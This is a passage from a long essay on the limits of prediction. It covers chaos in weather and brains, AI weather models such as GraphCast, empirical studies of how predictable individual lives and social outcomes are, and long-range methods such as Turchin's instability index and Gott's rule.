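Heat makes the atoms in the disks jiggle at random, so every bounce introduces a new small error that grows like the original one. Even with a perfect measurement at the start, the forecaster would have to follow the atoms as well. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) argues that the second law of thermodynamics rules this out, since anyone who could follow individual molecules could sort the fast from the slow and get useful energy without using any. Most physicists would put it less absolutely.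 Keeping and erasing the records of all those molecules uses at least as much energy as the sorting gains, so the law allows such tracking but makes it require a huge amount of energy.

All of this applies to a forecaster who only watches. Controlling the ball with repeated nudges is easier than predicting where it will go without them.

### Lorenz's argument of 1969

In the horizon formula, halving the error always adds the same amount of time, so a forecaster with good enough instruments could in principle see as far ahead as they liked. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasts may have a limit that they cannot pass, however small the error.

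People know Lorenz for the butterfly effect, though the phrase was not his. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) reports that Philip Merilees, who convened a conference session, put the butterfly in the title of Lorenz's talk while Lorenz was abroad. Lorenz himself had used a sea gull. The term "butterfly effect" now covers two different ideas. Lorenz's simple 1963 model showed that small errors grow exponentially, as in pinball. His 1969 argument was about what happens in a flow with motion on many scales at once.

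Air moves in swirls of every size, and the small ones change faster than the large ones. An error in the smallest swirls soon makes them unpredictable, and it then spreads to swirls twice as large, then twice as large again, until it reaches weather systems thousands of kilometres across. In a standard description of turbulence, halving a swirl's size shortens the time it takes to change by a factor of about 1.6. Suppose, for illustration, that the final step up to the largest weather systems takes five days. The step before it takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0, and the total is

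5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest swirls they measure, they can predict further ahead. But the gains shrink so fast that the forecast never reaches beyond 13.5 days, however small the swirls.

Whether the exact equations of fluid flow behave this way is an open question, according to *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, which connects it to the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems. In real air, friction smooths out swirls smaller than about a millimetre, but leaving out their terms hardly changes the sum because those terms are tiny.

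Detailed simulations broadly agree with Lorenz. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, by Selz and Craig, describes three stages of error growth. First, tiny errors grow explosively in storm clouds, so that within 6 to 12 hours the forecast no longer puts the clouds in the right places. Waves and air flowing out of the cloud tops then carry the errors into the surrounding atmosphere. Finally, the errors grow along with the large weather patterns, doubling about once a day, and reach the scale of the whole planet after about two weeks. In the paper's most detailed simulation, disturbances started at a thousandth of the usual measurement uncertainty, and the energy in the resulting wind differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours.

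Today's forecasts are still some way from this limit. Earlier work by Selz and colleagues suggests that the explosive stage starts to dominate only when measurement errors fall to about a tenth of their current size. Until then, better measurements should keep extending forecasts by a few days.

### A month of weather, with the answer known

Some researchers now think the two-week limit is wrong. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They ran it forward from a recorded state of the atmosphere, compared its forecast with what actually happened, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the difference, repeating the process many times.

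Adjusting the starting state cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average over 732 starting times in 2020. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, and some skill was detectable up to day 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors destroyed every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for a month. They suggest that errors in small swirls may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns.

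Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the outcome. The method may also have corrected faults in GraphCast instead of mistakes in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted states into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to match the known weather. This reduced its error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting state. Correcting the model differently for each day reduced the error by 87%. Since adjusting the model works about as well as adjusting the starting state, a good fit can't show which of them was wrong. Vonich and Hakim now say they are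 less sure that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit.

AI weather models also may not simulate error growth realistically. Selz and Craig gave six of them tiny disturbances, all on a single starting date in June 2021, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Small errors grew slowly from the start in some models and quickly in others, but the fast growth came only from numerical noise, and in two models it disappeared on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors did spread to larger scales, but that the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly.

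Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think AI weather models miss the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions but not how they amplify errors. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version that steps forward one hour at a time showed rapid growth of small errors but lost its skill after 2.0 days.

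The missing motions also let AI models run the weather backwards. One model trained to do this reconstructed conditions 6.5 days in the past with some skill, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy the information needed. GraphCast's month of skill may therefore partly reflect a simulated atmosphere that is smoother than the real one. The match with real weather still needs explaining, but overfitting is a serious possibility because there were millions of numbers to adjust and the answer was already known.

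Even if Vonich and Hakim's original reading is right, it would roughly double the horizon for weather, from two weeks to a month.

### Chaos in neurons and brains

If the brain is chaotic, the same limits apply to predicting what a particular person will do. The evidence for chaos is good in single neurons and small groups of them, but much weaker in whole brains.

Heninger and Johnson's *Chaos in Humans* reviews experiments at each scale. The standard equations for how a nerve cell fires, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out from the squid's giant nerve fibre, can produce steady, regular or chaotic activity. Researchers have seen signs of chaos in single neurons from sea slugs and spiny lobsters, though the sea slug recordings were short. The clearest result from a small network comes from guinea pigs, where errors in the state of a group of connected neurons doubled every 5 to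 10 milliseconds.

Neurons can also switch in and out of chaos. When researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people fewer than 9 times a second, the neurons responded to every flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeated every two flashes, and above 12, every four. Above 15, it became chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the animal detects a smell it has learned.

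To study whole brains, researchers mostly rely on EEG, which records electrical activity through the skull. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. Some studies find signs of chaos in normal EEG recordings, but others show that certain kinds of random noise would look the same. The evidence is much clearer for epileptic seizures, which are chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. However, a seizure isn't a good model of ordinary thought.

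An essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, with comments from 14 experts, concludes that nobody yet knows whether the brain is chaotic or close to the boundary of chaos. The ideal test would be to reset a brain repeatedly to nearly the same state and watch what follows, but this is impossible. Several experts stress that brains, unlike hurricanes, constantly correct themselves. One of them, Kanaka Rajan, points to theory and recordings in which neural circuits reduce their own chaos during attention to a sensory stimulus.

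The biggest gap in the argument is between atoms and behaviour. Random motion of atoms can make a decision unpredictable only if something amplifies it at every scale in between. If the noise averages out at one of those scales, for instance across the many molecules in a nerve cell, it doesn't affect the larger ones. Heninger and Johnson think the noise is probably amplified at every scale in at least some parts of the brain some of the time, but they have not shown that it is.

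AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) goes further and claims that even the most accurate possible copy of a chaotic brain would stop matching the original within about a second. That seems to confuse the Lyapunov time with the prediction horizon. If errors start at one part in a billion and double every half second, as in a slow seizure, they take about 30 doublings, or 15 seconds, to become large. The original and the copy might also fire different neurons and still finish the same sentence. Chaos in the brain would most plausibly make it impossible to predict close decisions and small matters of timing, such as which of two words a person uses or exactly when they leave the house.

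### Different people within a few generations

Small differences in timing can have large effects over generations because they change who is conceived. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that if your parents had conceived a child a month later, it would have come from a different egg and sperm and been a different person. He asked readers how many of them would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. He thought that if a community chose one large public policy over another, within a few centuries it would contain nobody who would have been born under the other policy.

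Much smaller changes should be enough. Each attempt at conception involves tens of millions of sperm or more, nearly all genetically different, and which one reaches the egg can depend on movements and timing. A delay of a few seconds will often produce a different child, as different from the original as a sibling would be. That child goes on to meet people, delay them and have children, which changes the timing of other conceptions.

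Descent alone would spread the change fairly quickly. If the new person and each of their descendants had two children, and no two descendants had children together, the 33rd generation would number more than eight billion, and a thousand years is about forty generations. The change would also spread between families, and the weather would carry it further. If Lorenz was right, any small disturbance of the air alters the weather all over the world within a few weeks. A change in rainfall affects when people leave work and who shares a bus shelter. Within months, some of the babies conceived far from the original disturbance would be different people.

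Each step is plausible, but the whole argument can't be tested, because nobody can run a century twice. The least certain part is how quickly small differences would grow into large ones. The argument also assumes that people will continue to have children in roughly the present way. It doesn't depend on whether the brain is chaotic, because the weather and which sperm fertilises an egg are sensitive enough to small changes by themselves.

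The philosopher James Lenman applied the same facts to ethics in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined an ancient bandit who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. He concluded that people have almost no idea of the total consequences of what they do, since sparing or taking a life changes who exists for the rest of history.

A population made up of different individuals could still have the same birth rate, speak the same languages and fight over the same borders, so the argument does not rule out forecasting these things. Whether they can be forecast depends largely on whether the effects of people like Napoleon average out in the long run, as Wells believed. If the Bonapartes had had a different child in 1769, Europe's history might have gone differently, or another ambitious officer might have taken Napoleon's place.

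### When averages survive and when they don't

The usual reply to arguments from chaos is that forecasters can predict statistics even when they can't predict individual events. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on 7 July 3026, but July that year will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the tilt of the Earth's axis will hardly have changed.

A simple equation shows how this can happen. Suppose a number *x* between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The resulting sequence is chaotic, and small errors double at each step on average. Sequences whose starting values differ by one part in ten million no longer resemble each other after about 22 steps. Yet from almost any starting value, *x* spends about 20% of its time below 0.1. A forecaster can therefore give a 20% probability that *x* will be below 0.1 at the millionth step without calculating the earlier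 steps.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* suggests that rules of thumb about how someone tends to behave may predict them better than a simulation of every neuron, just as climate records beat detailed weather models beyond two weeks. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made the related argument that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer-term goals. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. The data are weak evidence, since voters and company boards also choose people for charm. AI Impacts also notes that working out good rules of thumb can itself take a lot of intelligence.

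Like base rates, these statistics hold only while the rules of the system stay the same. If the 4 in the equation becomes 3.83, a change of about 4%, *x* soon settles into repeating three values close to 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. It never falls below 0.1 again, so the forecast of 20% is wrong. Heninger and Johnson make the general point that when a chaotic system's statistics drift unpredictably, its averages become impossible to forecast too.

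Earth's climate drifts partly because of people, so forecasting the average July temperature in 3026 requires predicting how much carbon dioxide they will have released by then, as well as the physics. Outside influences on a system also pose a problem for AI models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models trained on the output of detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce their statistics. But simplified models trained on data with some variables missing failed to reproduce how a system responds to outside influences.

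Averages can also fail as forecasts in a multistable system, which has several lasting patterns of behaviour and stays in whichever it falls into. Oceanographers have suspected since the 1960s that the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north may have two stable states, one strong and one weak. Long records taken during the strong state would be little help in predicting European winters during the weak one. Close to the threshold between the states, a small disturbance might determine which one the circulation settles into, making its long-run average very hard to predict.

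Human societies could be multistable too, but that is much harder to show. A climate scientist can run a model thousands of times from slightly different starting points and count how often each pattern appears. Historians have only one history to study, and they can't tell from it how close a society came to settling into a different pattern.

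## What data can predict about people and societies

Researchers have used records of millions of individual lives to measure how predictable people are, and the result depends mostly on what they try to predict. A phone company can usually guess where a customer will be in an hour, but hundreds of researchers with nine years of data about a family could barely predict whether its landlord would evict it in the next six years.

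### Where a person will be in an hour

In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain the next item in a record is. If a person spends a fraction *p(j)* of the time at place *j*, the entropy in bits is

S = −Σ p(j) × log₂ p(j)

Someone who never leaves home has an entropy of zero, while someone who is equally likely to be at any of 64 places has an entropy of 6 bits, because finding them would take six yes-or-no questions.

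Song and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, estimated the entropy of mobile phone users' movements. They selected 50,000 frequent phone users from about 10 million customers and used three months of billing records, which showed the nearest phone tower each time someone used their phone. Each tower covered about 3 square kilometres. A typical user had no record for about 70% of the hours, so the researchers extrapolated to what complete records would have shown and excluded the 5,000 users with the most gaps.

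The formula above ignores the order of visits, which contains a lot of information. For example, someone who has just left the gym may always go home next. To include order, researchers borrow a method from file compression. For each point in the record, they find the length of the shortest sequence of places starting there that hasn't appeared earlier. In a repetitive record these sequences are long, which means the entropy is low. With order included, a typical user had an entropy of 0.8 bits, which is as uncertain as a choice between 2^0.8, or 1.7, places.

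A result called Fano's inequality converts entropy into the highest success rate, Π, that any method could reach when guessing among *N* places:

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π)

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the second is the uncertainty about where the person is if it is wrong. With an entropy of 0.8 bits and 64 places, Π is about 93%. Song and colleagues found a similar ceiling for almost everyone, including people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres. Guessing each user's most frequent location for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time.

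Most of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, analysed location data from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study, most of them university students. At a scale similar to Song's, guessing that people would not move was right 88% of the time, against an upper limit of 95.5%. For predicting only where a person would go next, the limit fell to 71%, and a simple model that used the person's current place was right 40% of the time. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) reports typical limits near 40% and 50%, from the same kind of calculation, for two services where users log the places they visit.

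The ceiling applies to a forecaster who sees only past locations, and it assumes that the person's habits stay the same. A forecaster who could also read the person's calendar might exceed it.

Even a 93% ceiling is of little use for judging how predictable life choices are. The calculation needs a record with hundreds of repetitions, and most people choose a career, marry or emigrate only a few times. A forecaster can also score highly overall by predicting ordinary hours well, while failing completely at the moments that matter. If someone moves to another city once in ten years, failing to predict the move adds only one wrong hour out of about 88,000, which hardly changes the score.

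### Six years in a child's life

The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions about these larger events using a long-running study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, which oversampled families with unmarried parents. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams were given nearly 13,000 variables about more than 4,000 families, from the child's birth to age nine, and predicted six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades, the child's persistence, the family's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the main caregiver took part in job training. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

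They used a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and predicting the average for every family gives an R² of about 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, R² is the same as the skill measure in the rain example, where the better forecaster scored 0.57. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

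Those six outcomes could have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight, household income and whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, with R² between about 0.5 and 0.63.

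Even for height at 15, complicated models added little. Sex alone explained about a third of the variation, and a model using sex and the child's height percentile at nine did as well as the best of the thousands of models. Across all 484 outcomes, the selected model beat a regression on a single variable by a median of 0.01. The study's results so far use only 2,121 families and standard methods, and newer AI models might do better.

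A prediction can fail for two reasons, which statisticians separate like this:

expected squared error = (variation among people with identical data) + (squared error in the model's estimate of their average)

More cases and better algorithms reduce the second term. Only better information about each person reduces the first.

A Dutch competition gives some idea of how large each part is. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some entries used a survey in which only 1,382 people had known outcomes. Others used government registers covering about 6 million people, with decades of data on their income, education, homes and relatives.

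The F1 score combines the share of actual parents that a model identified with the share of its predicted parents who had a child. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which explains part of the gap, but the small survey still did at least as well after the researchers adjusted for this. Its advantage came mostly from asking people whether they planned to have children. Predictions based on that answer alone scored 0.64.

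Training the register models on more than about 100,000 people made little difference. A language model and another neural network trained on life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below an older method that combines many decision trees. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of new parents. These results suggest that the algorithms were using nearly all the predictive information in the data, although they might also have all missed the same patterns.

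### The same songs in eight worlds

Outcomes get harder to predict when people influence each other. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the best-known test, the Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

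Every world started with zero downloads, the same songs and the same mix of visitors, yet different songs became hits. The song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Very good songs rarely did badly and very bad ones rarely did well, but a song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a world where visitors could see each other's choices. When the site listed songs in order of popularity, which made copying easier, the hits became bigger and harder to predict.

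To predict the winners, even a forecaster who knew everything about the songs would have had to know who would arrive first and what they would happen to click on.

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to work out how much of this kind of failure comes from missing data and how much from randomness. They predicted how many times users would share each of 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular websites, using only information available before the tweet appeared. This is much harder than predicting after seeing how a tweet does in its first hour, because early success tends to bring more success.

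The study's best model for predicting a tweet's success reached an R² of 0.48. The tweet's content was almost no help, with an R² below 0.05, while the average success of the user's past tweets predicted nearly as well as all the data combined.

Martin and colleagues then simulated a network of 7 million accounts in which they knew everything relevant to a forecast, including exactly how contagious each post was. They started each post from the same account 1,000 times and recorded how much the results varied. When all posts were equally contagious, perfect knowledge gave an R² of 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% from post to post, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, probably because the most contagious posts also have the most variable results. Small errors in estimating contagiousness also lowered R². They concluded that the practical limit is probably not far above the 0.48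 they had reached.

That is plausible, but the simulation assumes some of its conclusion by treating each decision to share as a toss of a weighted coin. The decisions might look less random to someone who knew which followers were awake, bored and interested in the topic. The simulation shows how unpredictable a cascade is if individual choices are random, but not how random those choices are.

### AI models of human choices

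Some researchers now use language models to predict people's choices. The largest such project is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*. They took Llama 3.1, a general language model, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play.

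Centaur predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data, and in almost every experiment it did so better than the specialised models psychologists had built. The geometric average of the probabilities it gave to people's actual choices was about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models. It also stayed ahead when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or added a third slot machine.

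Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give one particular answer, but Centaur often kept giving the answers people had given in the original task. It may be picking up statistical patterns in the transcripts, such as people repeating their last choice. Those patterns can be enough to predict another participant in a similar experiment, but they may fail in new situations, including those centuries ahead.

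Language models can also predict the average result of an experiment. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments that measured 476 effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as many different Americans would. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. Human forecasters did no better. GPT-4 exaggerated the size of the effects, but newer models may have improved on it.

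Results for specific individuals are more mixed. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then matched about 69% of each person's answers to a long social survey. The participants themselves matched only about 81% of their earlier answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) reported much weaker results for "digital twins" that a Columbia University team built from people's answers to hundreds of questions. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between twins and people averaged only about 0.2.

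Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Many of the survey questions Park's team used concern stable facts and attitudes that come up in a long interview. These experiments all test what people answer or choose within minutes or weeks, not what they will do over the next ten years.

### What far more data could add

A superintelligence could probably remove most of the error from imperfect models, but the Dutch competition suggests that this wouldn't improve predictions from existing data much. New information would help more. Asking people about their plans improved predictions more than decades of records on the whole population did, and an AI that talked with everyone every day would know far more about their plans than an annual survey does. It could also use health and genetic data, which the Dutch researchers didn't have. Combining the survey with the registers raised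 the score from 0.63 to 0.68 in a subset of the data, so using different sources together does help somewhat.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how far such improvements could go. They simulated people whose age, partnership and plans were known exactly and who always acted on those plans. Chance determined only the month of conception, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth, and whether contraception failed. The real models scored 0.76 on the survey. A model given complete information about everything else would have scored between 0.86 and 0.94, depending mainly on how many births result from failed contraception.

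That ceiling is probably too high for any realistic forecaster, because real people change their minds, split up and fall ill. But some of what the simulation treats as chance has causes in the body, so an AI that could measure individual cells might reduce that uncertainty.

Collecting more data before a forecast can't capture events that happen after it. A layoff at 40 may depend on a merger that two companies haven't yet discussed, and a marriage may depend on who else comes to a party. Predicting one family's life in detail therefore requires predicting the people around it, and then the people around them, and small errors grow along the way. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the American study to learn why predictions about them go wrong (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). In their 2023 working paper on this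 research, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, they argued that people should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

In *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane claims that it is impossible in principle to predict complex behaviour precisely. The measurements show only that existing data predict most life events poorly and that chance sets some limit on prediction, at least for births. Nobody has measured how low that limit is for jobs, crimes or friendships.

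### Why averages are steadier

If people act independently, it is easy to predict from the same Dutch data how many people will have a child, even though it is hard to predict which ones will. About 15% of the 5.9 million people in the registers had a child within three years. If each person had an independent 15% chance, the expected number would be about 880,000, with a typical error of only about 870, or 0.1%.

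In general, if one person's outcome typically differs from the average by σ, the typical error for the average of *n* independent people is

error = σ / √n

An average over a hundred times as many people is ten times as precise, which is why Laplace's birth registers were so regular. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier model of Twitter cascades whose predictions were almost perfect on average, with an R² of 0.98 for groups of cascades, but reached only 0.34 for individual ones.

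People don't act independently, though. According to Statistics Netherlands, Dutch births fell from about 179,000 in 2021 to about 168,000 in 2022. That drop is about 20 times what chance would typically produce if births were independent of each other. Couples heard the same news, faced the same house prices and had lived through the same pandemic.

If every pair of people has a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the error becomes

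error = σ × √(1/n + ρ × (1 − 1/n))

As *n* grows, the first term approaches zero but the second doesn't. With a correlation of just 0.01, the average of eight billion people is no more predictable than the average of 100 independent people. Copying can create such a correlation even when people have nothing else in common, as it did in the Music Lab.

The averaging rule also fails when one case can be as large as all the others combined. Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). The two world wars caused most of the battle deaths, so a forecaster who predicted the other 93 perfectly but missed those two would have been badly wrong about the total.

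The mathematics of such cases is discouraging. Suppose the chance that a case exceeds a size *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^α. When α is between 1 and 2, the error in the average shrinks only as

n^−(1 − 1/α)

If α is 1.1, making the average ten times as precise takes 100 billion times as many cases, which is close to the number of people who have ever lived. If α is 1 or less, the average never settles, however many cases are added. Clauset estimated that α is about 0.5 for wars. A war can't kill more people than exist, so the average death toll would eventually settle, but two centuries of wars are far too few to estimate it.

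Modern societies may be getting harder to average in both ways. In *FuturICT*, a proposal for a large European research project, the physicist and sociologist Dirk Helbing (2011) argued that correlations dominate strongly connected systems and that extreme events are more common in them. He was making a case for funding, and he asserted this more than he demonstrated it. If he is right, the two formulas suggest that a world with one financial system and a few AI models advising everyone could behave more like a handful of people than like eight billion.

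In *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), the physicist Didier Sornette is more hopeful. He points to Rule 110, a simple program that repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. It can carry out any computation, so in general the only way to learn exactly what it will do is to run it. Yet when the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and kept only the most relevant details, the blocks followed simpler, predictable rules. Sornette thinks the social sciences can also make predictions by ignoring detail. For example, he says people need to forecast only the major turning points in health, love and work, not when they will visit a shop.

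But the Fragile Families and Dutch results concern just such turning points, which were difficult to predict. Cantrell and colleagues found that broad measures, such as a hardship score combining 11 questions, were more predictable than single answers, but the median R² rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. Ignoring detail helps when a simpler rule exists at the larger scale, but someone still has to find that rule and show that it lasts.

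### Traces of conditions centuries ago

Some economists think that differences between societies last. In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong scored the technology used in the territories of more than 100 modern countries in 1000 BC, at the start of the common era and in 1500. The technologies included writing, iron tools, ploughs and ocean-going ships. Places with more technology in 1500 tend to be richer today. Technology in 1000 BC has a weaker link to present wealth, but the differences of that time had partly persisted to 1500.

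A forecaster in 1500 could not have used this result as it stands. The link becomes much stronger when the economists score each country by where its present population's ancestors lived in 1500. Most Americans and Australians, for example, descend from people who then lived on other continents. To use this stronger link, the forecaster would have had to foresee the European conquests, the slave trade and five centuries of migration. Extrapolating without that knowledge could have been misleading. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002) found in *Reversal of Fortune* that among places Europeans colonised, those that were richer in 1500 tend to be poorer now.

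In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), Nathan Nunn used shipping records and documents listing the ethnic origins of enslaved people to estimate how many were taken from each of 52 modern African countries between 1400 and 1900. The countries that lost the most people for their size were the poorest in 2000.

Nunn argued that the slave trade caused poverty rather than the reverse. He showed that the trade took more people from areas that had been densely populated, which usually means prosperous. He also used each country's distance from the places that bought slaves, which affected how many people traders took but, he argued, had little other effect on incomes in 2000. His results are good evidence that a large shock can leave effects lasting more than a century, but not that anyone in 1400 could have predicted the shock.

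Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, has questioned the statistics in this line of research. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, language, religion and income, so 50 neighbouring countries aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence. Ignoring this correlation makes a coincidence look like a strong result.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with spatial noise, random numbers smoothed so that nearby places have similar values. In many of the studies, the noise explained present-day outcomes better than the real history did. The historical variables could also often "explain" random noise with high statistical confidence.

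Kelly's test shows that many of these results are much less certain than they looked, but it doesn't show which of the links are real. The researchers also already knew which countries had become rich when they decided what to look for in the past, a problem for forecasting that better statistics wouldn't fix. No one has yet used such a link to forecast a later century and had the forecast checked.

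### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, wrote in a February 2010 letter to the journal *Nature* that the United States and Western Europe were likely to become more unstable over the next decade. He had noticed peaks in American political violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which suggested another around 2020.

He also had a theory of what causes such peaks. When the supply of workers grows faster than the demand for them, wages stagnate and ordinary people become easier to mobilise. The rich get richer, and more people with wealth or advanced degrees compete for a fixed number of powerful positions. Meanwhile the state runs into debt and loses public trust. Turchin combines the three in an index:

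political stress = (popular discontent) × (competition among elites) × (weakness of the state)

Because he multiplies the three factors, the index rises steeply when they all get worse together and stays low if any one is close to zero.

In 2020 the United States had its largest protests in decades, and in January 2021 a crowd attacked the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming an election result. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev had by then reviewed the forecast in *The 2010 Structural-Demographic Forecast for the 2010–2020 Decade* (2020) and found that demonstrations and riots had become more common in the United States and in much of Western Europe.

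Turchin deserves some credit for publishing a forecast that could be proved wrong, which few historians do. But the forecast gave no probability and didn't define how much instability would confirm it, and he helped to grade it himself. The pandemic, which his theory didn't predict, may also partly explain the timing. The 50-year pattern is based on only three peaks, and the peak expected around 1820 didn't occur.

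A rough calculation shows how much one successful forecast should change someone's mind. Suppose that growing instability had an 80% chance if Turchin's theory was right, and a 40% chance judging by base rates alone. The success then doubles the odds that the theory is right, so someone who began by giving it a 20% chance should now give it 33%. Ten more forecasts with dates and probabilities, for countries Turchin had not studied, would test the theory better than further argument about 2020. Even then, the theory would have a record only for forecasts about a decade ahead.

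### Gott's rule for old institutions

For much longer horizons, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a method that needs no theory of society and only one piece of data. He got the idea in 1969 on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit, so it had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's existence. In that case, the Wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993).

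Take an institution that is 1,000 years old, and let *r* be the fraction of its total life that has already passed. If the observer has arrived at a random moment in that life, *r* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so there is a 95% chance that it lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The time left is

time left = age × (1 − r) / r

Gott's rule gives 95% confidence that an institution now 1,000 years old will last between about 26 and 39,000 more years. The limits depend on *r*, the fraction of its total lifespan that has already passed. If *r* is 0.975, the institution has 1,000 × 0.025/0.975, or about 26, years left. If *r* is 0.025, it has 39,000.

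The interval is so wide that it hardly helps anyone. It includes an institution that disappears before a child born today turns 30, and one that outlasts the present by more than seven times the age of writing. The same reasoning gives a single probability for lasting at least another *T* years:

probability = age / (age + T)

For France's Fifth Republic, which began in 1958, the chance of lasting until 3026 is 68/1,068, or about 6%.

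Gott's rule depends on the assumption that the observer arrives at a random moment and knows nothing else that matters. The physicist Carlton Caves used dogs to show how badly this assumption can fail. The rule gives a dog a 50% chance of living to twice its present age, so Caves listed dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it wouldn't. Gott didn't take the bet. People know how long dogs live, which is a far better guide to a dog's remaining years than the rule.

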